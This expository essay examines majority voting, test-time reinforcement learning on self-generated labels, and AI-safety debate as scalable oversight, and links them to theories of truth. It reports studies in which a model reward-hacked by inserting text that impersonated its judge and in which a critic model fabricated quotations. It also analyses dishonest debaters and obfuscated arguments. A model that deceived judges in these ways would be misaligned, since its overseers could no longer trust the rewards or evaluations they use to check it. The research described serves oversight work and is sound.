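Voting without discussion is still hard to outperform when each problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Yang and colleagues propose a method to replace self-consistency voting, but they found that this voting raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.6% to 53.2%.

The strongest results come from votes across models on competition mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) took 12 solutions to each problem from one model, Qwen3-235B, and compared ways of choosing among them. These included the usual majority vote among the 12 and a majority vote by a panel of four models from different developers, each of which solved the problem once. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the vote among the 12 got 11 right and the panel got 17. The panel picked a correct solution whenever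 at least one of the 12 was correct. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel scored 72.6% and the vote among the 12 scored 65.4%.

Part of such a gain could come from panel members that are better at mathematics than Qwen3-235B. Liu also compared panels with single models of matched accuracy, and attributed the panels' advantage to different models making different mistakes.

These results seem to conflict with those on judges and on Colombian law, but Liu's analysis helps to reconcile them. Suppose each problem has one especially tempting wrong answer, which a model that errs chooses with probability *s*. The chance that all *M* models in a panel choose that answer is then the chance that they all err multiplied by *s*ᴹ. For four models, *s*ᴹ is 0.0016 if *s* is 0.2 and 0.41 if *s* is 0.8. A slip in a long calculation can produce almost any number, so *s* is small. A multiple-choice question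 has only a few wrong options, and its author may have written one of them to be tempting, so *s* may be larger.

The measurements fit this account. Liu found that the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer for none of the AIME problems, 3% of GPQA Diamond questions, and 14% of questions on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects with ten options per question. On GPQA Diamond, the panel's advantage over an ordinary vote was too small to be significant. A few of the unanimous errors on MMLU-Pro may be mistakes in the answer key, but for the rest, the votes are as unanimous as when every model is right.

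## Training a model on its own majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) turns the majority vote into a training reward. Self-consistency voting leaves the model unchanged, whereas in TTRL each vote alters the model that produces the next samples. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes nearly the same procedure under the name self-rewarded training. A program repeats four steps:

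1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that matches the label and 0 to the others.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the rewarded samples more probable, using 32 of the 64.

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions they later tested it on. The training used only the questions, so it did not leak the answers. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer.

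| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | After TTRL | Llama-3.1-8B | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

The Qwen gains on MATH-500 may not come entirely from the vote. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, notes that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. Random rewards helped little with Llama models or on the newer AIME 2025, so TTRL's gains with Llama are better evidence that the vote itself helps.

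### Wrong labels and right rewards

On AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which the label is wrong but a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0.

| Sampled answers | Label | Samples rewarded | Correct rewards |
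|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 12, 3, 5, 8, 9, 20, 24, 31 | 7 | The two 7s | 7 of 10 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 12, 5 | 7 | The six 7s | 1 of 10 |

When the label is wrong, a sample gets an incorrect reward only if it matches the label or gives the correct answer. If these two groups make up shares *m* and *c* of the samples, the share of correct rewards is 1 − *m* − *c*. The AIME figures imply that *m* + *c* averaged only about 13% on the mislabelled problems, so the model's wrong answers were widely scattered.

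The share of correct rewards makes the training signal look better than it is, because every rewarded sample in both rows of the table is wrong. TTRL usually relies on an algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a question from each sample's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that when a share *f* of the samples is rewarded, each of those samples gets a weight of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). This weight is 2 for each 7 in the scattered case and 0.8 in the concentrated one, so training reinforces each sample that matches a false label more strongly when fewer samples match it.

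Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a better explanation of why wrong labels do so little harm. Each update in their main experiment combines 256 questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct labels tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while errors on unrelated questions push in unrelated directions. Going from 16 questions to 256 multiplies the common push by 16 but the sum of the unrelated pushes by only about 4. They estimate that the first update made correct answers more probable on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

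On this account, the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors have something in common. Wilson and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 30% of correct rewards left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. They expect majority labels to fail on widely held misconceptions. Even on mathematics, where majority labels worked well at every stage they examined, training on correct labels gave a better final result.

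### Sampling error and false majorities

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in majority labels into two parts. The first comes from drawing too few samples, which can make the vote miss the population majority, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples. The second comes from the population majority itself being wrong.

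For a question with two possible answers, let *B* be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the probability that a vote among *m* samples differs from the population majority. The probability of a wrong label is then

*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*

which is *V* when the population majority is right and 1 − *V* when it is wrong. By the bound given earlier for Condorcet's theorem, *V* shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. With 64 samples that are each right with probability 0.7, the label is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. If that probability is 0.3, the label is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. Across many questions, the error rate therefore settles at the share of questions on which the population majority is wrong.

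Sampling alone cannot show which questions those are. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, any statistic computed from its samples has the same value whether A or B is correct. Determining which answer is correct requires something outside the samples, such as a label, a tool, or an assumption about the kind of question on which the model is reliable.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost none of the majority answers were correct at any point in training, yet the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer rose towards one. Accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was larger on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where TTRL reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Both final accuracies are from the end of training, because finding the point where accuracy was highest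 would require the correct answers.

### How a false majority strengthens itself

Rewarding the majority answer makes it more common in the next round of samples, and so more likely to win again. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect for an update that reaches the best balance between the current reward and a penalty for departing from the previous model. The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer against all others by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If this factor is 2, the 7s in the concentrated example rise from 60% of samples to 75%, and the correct 12s fall from 30% to 19%. After three such updates, the shares are 92% and 6%.

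A real update moves the model only part of the way toward always giving its majority answer. But He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share, that share approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is correct.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, training turned failure into success on only 0.7% of problems and lowered accuracy on 21.6%. The models could already solve another 44.5%, and training mainly made the right answer more frequent. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Selecting problems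 by their bad outcome guarantees some decline, but the starting figure shows that many of the lost answers had once been in the majority.

Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, can warn of falling accuracy without using labels. It rises early in training, while no answer has a stable majority, and collapses before accuracy visibly falls. A low flip rate is ambiguous, however, because the majority answer also stops changing when the model settles on the right one. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, showed little of this decline in accuracy on MATH-500, since it already solved about three quarters of the problems.

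*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides direct evidence that false labels cause the collapse. Training on majority labels improved a model and then rapidly ruined it, but removing the wrong labels, which required knowing the correct answers, kept training stable. He et al. saw the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority labels at first matched training on correct labels, but later accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Even their most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

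Collapse can also produce agreement that doesn't depend on the question. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave 0 as its final answer. A model that answers 0 to everything always agrees with itself and gets the full reward. This error is the same on every question, so it doesn't cancel out across a batch, unlike the errors Wilson and colleagues studied.

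Training on fewer questions seems to make collapse less likely. In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable for 600 steps on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. When they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, accuracy on other benchmarks still improved. That gain cannot have come from correct labels, so part of what the model learns from TTRL may be general habits, such as putting the answer in the expected format. Training can still collapse on a small set, as it did on AIME 2025 with only 30 problems.

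### Rewards for certainty

Some methods reward a model for being certain instead of for agreeing with itself. One common measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next word,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

which is 1 bit if two words are equally probable and 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The reward is higher when the average entropy over the answer is lower. Self-certainty instead measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all words. Neither measure requires a short final answer that a program can count, so both can be applied to tasks where voting is difficult.

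He et al. compared majority voting with four certainty rewards. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. A hundred words with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, while ten have 0.35. Rewards for low entropy made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy.

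These rewards help when the model's confident answers are already right. He and colleagues isolated the effect by training a model with an entropy reward on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Results across models fit this pattern. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an entropy reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 16.7% on AIME 2025, but the same model collapsed on MATH-500, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed on all four mathematics benchmarks. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that rewards derived from a model's own outputs worked for Qwen models on mathematics and science, which their pretraining covers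 well, but not for Qwen models on graph puzzles or for Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B could learn from such rewards after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and more pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect, since both steps give the model information that its own certainty could not supply.

### What the remedies add

Several proposed remedies use only the model's own samples. Yan and colleagues reward the top answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalize answers that are both rare and uncertain, reasoning that wrong answers are easier to recognize than right ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 samples per question, their method reached 26.9% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for TTRL. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than TTRL on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark.

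In the scattered example above, this rule withholds the reward from 7, which has only 20% of the votes. It may also penalize the correct answer, 12, because its 10% share counts as rare. In the concentrated example, 7 has 60% of the votes and a lead of 30 points, so it passes both tests and gets the reward even though it is wrong.

The same limit applies to methods that reweight updates. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to reduce or skip updates on problems that seem at risk. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it also collapsed in the AIME 2025 setting described above. They designed it only for errors that come from limited sampling, and they acknowledge that a decisive false majority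 will look reliable.

Tool checks bring in information from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second model turns each solution into a short program, a computer runs it, and an answer that matches the result gets extra votes. If a verified solution counts as five votes, verifying one solution with the answer 12 in the concentrated example would give 12 seven votes, against six for the answer 7. The method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons and raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checks by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

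The computer runs the program reliably, but a language model writes it, and the program may rest on the same misreading of the problem as the solution it checks. Liao and colleagues found that the checks were about 73% accurate for one model. Giving verified answers extra weight worked better than counting only those answers. When a very weak model wrote the programs, the labels were less stable than with plain voting.

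*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets outside information from labels on other questions. It uses them to train a "rectifier" to judge solutions, with emphasis on popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones, and then freezes it. If the rectifier rejects the majority answer, it checks the runner-up, and if it rejects both, no sample gets a reward. On the same 92,160 samples, this removed 73% of the rewards that majority voting gave to wrong answers, though it also withheld more rewards from right ones. Final accuracy rose in all nine configurations tested, for example from 56.1% to 59.4% for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC problems. The method assumes that what the rectifier learned from labelled questions carries over to unlabelled ones. Shen and colleagues tested this only within mathematics, and the assumption is least certain for tasks too hard for people to label.

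### Agreement as a product of training

TTRL assumes the same consensus theory as self-consistency voting, since it gives the highest reward when all samples agree, whatever their answer. Unlike voting, though, TTRL increases the agreement it measures. If 95% of a model's samples match after such training, their agreement is weaker evidence of a right answer than it would have been before training, because training would also have increased agreement on a wrong majority answer.

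This is a serious problem for a theory that identifies truth with actual agreement. During the run on AIME 2025, the model came close to unanimity on wrong answers. The theory would imply that those answers were becoming true, although the contest problems had not changed.

A follower of Habermas could reply that this agreement does not count, just as a unanimous vote does not count when a committee fines members for voting against the majority. But legitimate inquiry also changes the people who take part in it. Pupils who learn arithmetic come to agree on sums, and their teacher may have rewarded them for it. The difference seems to be that the teacher's rewards depended on the correct answers. Checking a model's answers with tools makes its training depend partly on the facts too. A consensus theorist who uses this dependence to separate good agreement from manufactured agreement has already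 accepted an element of correspondence.

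## Debate before a judge

In debate, two copies of a language model argue about an answer, and a judge decides which of them is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Unlike discussions that end in a vote, debate is competitive, and only the judge's verdict counts. The method needs no ground-truth labels, but it works only if the verdicts tend to favour true answers.

### The protocol and its central bet

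Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. A debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training makes winning statements more probable.

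Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the express service. Ideally, the debate goes on until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

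The central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An opponent can refute a false story by exposing one flaw, so a liar has to defend every part of it. If the assumption is right, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training should lead both debaters to do so. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and with random pixels it identified 59.4% of the digits. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the researchers tried all nine possible lies on each image and counted any success as a win for the liar. When the liar did not have to name a digit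 in advance, the honest player won on only 74.4% of images. This is limited evidence about debates in words, because neither player could lie about a pixel.

### What a weak judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also used an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In the analogy, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that reads a question and some statements and then accepts or rejects.

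Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model supplies a solution to check, the judge can handle the larger class NP. For example, it may be hard to find an exam timetable without clashes but easy to check one. A debate adds an opponent's reply. Alice's answer to a question *q* then wins only if she has a statement *x* that *H* accepts whatever reply *y* Bob makes:

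∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second figure is wrong and challenges it. Alice splits that figure the same way, and Bob again picks the half with the false count, until she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add up her figures and check whether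 15 is prime. A range of 16 numbers takes four challenges, and a range of a trillion would take forty.

The analogy assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs in the final check. Irving and colleagues worried about the second assumption because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A judge who likes a false answer may therefore accept it despite a sound objection. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey from Google DeepMind, Irving and Askell later suggested that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

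### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could expose the false prime count only because he knew the right figure for every range. Finding those figures for a trillion numbers would take far more computing power than the judge's check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can take exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that a person could check, so the method loses the advantage of examining only the disputed part.

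If debaters instead split claims into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. He knows that one of the ten statements is false but has to guess which one to challenge.

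*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

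Apart from a weight that depends on the round, Alice's reward in each round is

*s* × (*z* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability and *s* is +1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. In the last round *z* is the person's judgment, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds it depends on Bob's estimates for the next set of claims.

In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. His estimates then imply that the number is not prime, and he gives each of Alice's ten statements a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and calls 0.9 too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average reward is therefore zero when she cannot locate the error.

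The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim and ρ a measure of how fragile her arguments are. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on almost every question, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob does enough computing. A prover who is right 60% of the time can therefore earn little more than 60% of what an honest one is sure to earn.

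The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up. It also assumes stability, which means that if each of the smaller answers is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Errors in ten of the 40 would erase the majority. If those ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 20 steps that all have to be right is more fragile. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 5% chance of error but the proof always fails, so ρ is 20.

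If every available argument for a true claim is too fragile, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since an estimator cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the authors found and corrected.

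The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only when each claim splits into very few parts. With *q* parts, the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The bound also grows as 1/η², and η has to be small compared with the honest prover's reward, which is only 1/256 when ρ is 4 and there are three splits.

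The theorem also does not establish whether training would find the strategies it describes. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained provers and estimators on questions about long texts, with stronger models giving the final judgments. The trained models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou argue that small scale does not fully explain the failure. This is hard to accept on their evidence, because both debaters started from a one-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training.

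### Surviving objections and winning the verdict

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name "pragmatist theory of truth" covers two different kinds of theory, and debate has features of both. The formula in Irving and colleagues' analogy is close to Peirce's test of unlimited inquiry, since Alice's answer wins only if she can meet every possible objection. But the formula has a limited number of turns, after which *H* decides.

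A real debate tests an answer much less than unlimited inquiry would. The opponent raises a few of the many possible objections, the exchange soon stops, and a fallible judge's decision determines the reward. This is closer to James's theory, on which a true belief is one that works, if "works" means "wins the verdict". Any answer that wins gets the full reward, whatever the facts, so debate assumes, in the sense defined earlier, a theory on which truth is what convinces the judge. It does not assume Peirce's theory, because an answer that would survive unlimited inquiry can lose a short debate before a confused judge. The designers reward winning because they hope it indicates that the answer would survive further challenge.

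James would have rejected such a narrow version of his view, because he was concerned with what works in the long run. An overestimate of the load a bridge can carry may satisfy a judge today, but it stops working when a lorry too heavy for the bridge tries to cross.

Bertrand Russell objected to James's theory in a 1908 essay. He argued that if truth were usefulness, we would have to find out whether a belief has good effects before we could call it true, and that this is often harder than finding out whether the belief is true. For example, it is easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible are good on the whole. Russell also thought that James had confused a criterion of truth with its meaning. A library's catalogue is a good guide to which books the library has, but saying that a book is listed there doesn't mean the same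 as saying that the library has it.

Russell's point about difficulty does not apply to debate, where engineers use the verdict because it is easier to observe than the truth. His comparison with the catalogue does apply, and training makes the problem worse because it rewards debaters for the verdict. Similarly, if a library paid its staff for every new catalogue entry, the catalogue would soon list books the library did not own.

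Debate also needs a judge who does not equate truth with winning, because the instruction to choose the debater who is right gives the judge no guidance if "right" means "chosen by the judge". The judge has to try to work out how things are, whatever the objective rewards.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater ability. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a human study in which the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. That answer has an even chance of being wrong, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time.

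Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it also helped when language models argued. In both studies, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering the question alone. Debate did not significantly outperform the judge alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

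Hiding the text from the judge may explain much of this pattern. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence of a story gives the judge a fact that takes little skill to use. A judge who can already see everything relevant needs help with reasoning instead, and has to understand that help well enough to know whether to trust it.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about science and technology outside their expertise. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers selected the claims so that about half of the participants would start with a mistaken view of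 the general topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. One would expect this difference if people respond to good arguments, because a debate always includes someone arguing for the truth, while a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Accuracy after debate was still only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each figure rests on roughly a hundred judgments.

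In another experiment, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was far from statistically significant. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote gave the best result, an increase from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Language models gained less from debate as judges than the human participants did. When the models were not prompted to hold a particular view beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Judges who start at about 85% have less room to improve than the human participants, and they have more correct judgments that a debate can overturn, because every debate also presents the best available case for a falsehood.

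Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss the debates. When all the judges on a panel were alike, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, even though those with the right answer had been more confident. On mixed panels, the pattern reversed. If wrong positions can be more persuasive among similar models, Irving and colleagues' assumption may fail for some judges.

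### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so it never had to argue for a solution it would reject.

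The last column of the table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
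| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not significant. The gain for the first pair was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so the wording of the instructions matters a good deal.

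A stronger debater does not guarantee a gain. The Qwen3.5-122B pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but only the first benefits. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims against the problem. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less after the critic objected, treating the objection as testimony to summarize.

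Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so these results cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they report gains for the same three pairs across code, logic and mathematics, and describe a minimum ability the judge has to reach.

Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on long exchanges to narrow a dispute to a point the judge can check. The experiment's design may explain the result, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and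 so acted more like a second examiner than an opponent.

### Resolving the disagreement instead

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competitive debate with collaboration. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the result. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where the two models had given different answers and one of them was right.

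| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. It did worse than showing the judge each model's separate case, so the exchange itself seems to have confused these judges.

The figure for disagreement resolution depends more on the advisers than on the judge. The advisers came to agree in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which adviser to trust would have done slightly better.

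Disagreement resolution can also end in what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, where the model with the right answer gives it up. On the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, judges were about 38% accurate when one pair of models used disagreement resolution, compared with about 57% when the models advised them separately. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution also assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate for models that may not be. Because it tests an answer by whether the models agree on it, rather than by whether it survives an opponent's arguments, it moves back towards a consensus theory.

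### Debate as a training reward

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments have only tested whether it helps a judge. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which reported a gain of about 4% in judge accuracy on questions about texts hidden from the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate can prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high reward without doing the task well. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

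In each debate, Alice writes a solution and Bob criticizes it. The same model plays both parts. The judge then gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. In the baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to write passages that impersonated the judge or an approving reviewer. About 90% of her solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice did not learn to do this, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

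Peak accuracy on new problems was 0.726 without Bob, 0.747 with him and 0.773 when the correct answers determined the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy Alice lost by having a judge instead of correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because stopping at the peak would require labels.

Slower training may explain some of that stability. The learning rate for debate was cut to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, which left less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training would not easily explain the higher peak, though.

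Debate helped most when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level debate reached with the normal judge, although her replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations. In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction.

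These results depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's own account of the work, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to a solution Alice has already written. A word limit reduces this advantage but may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

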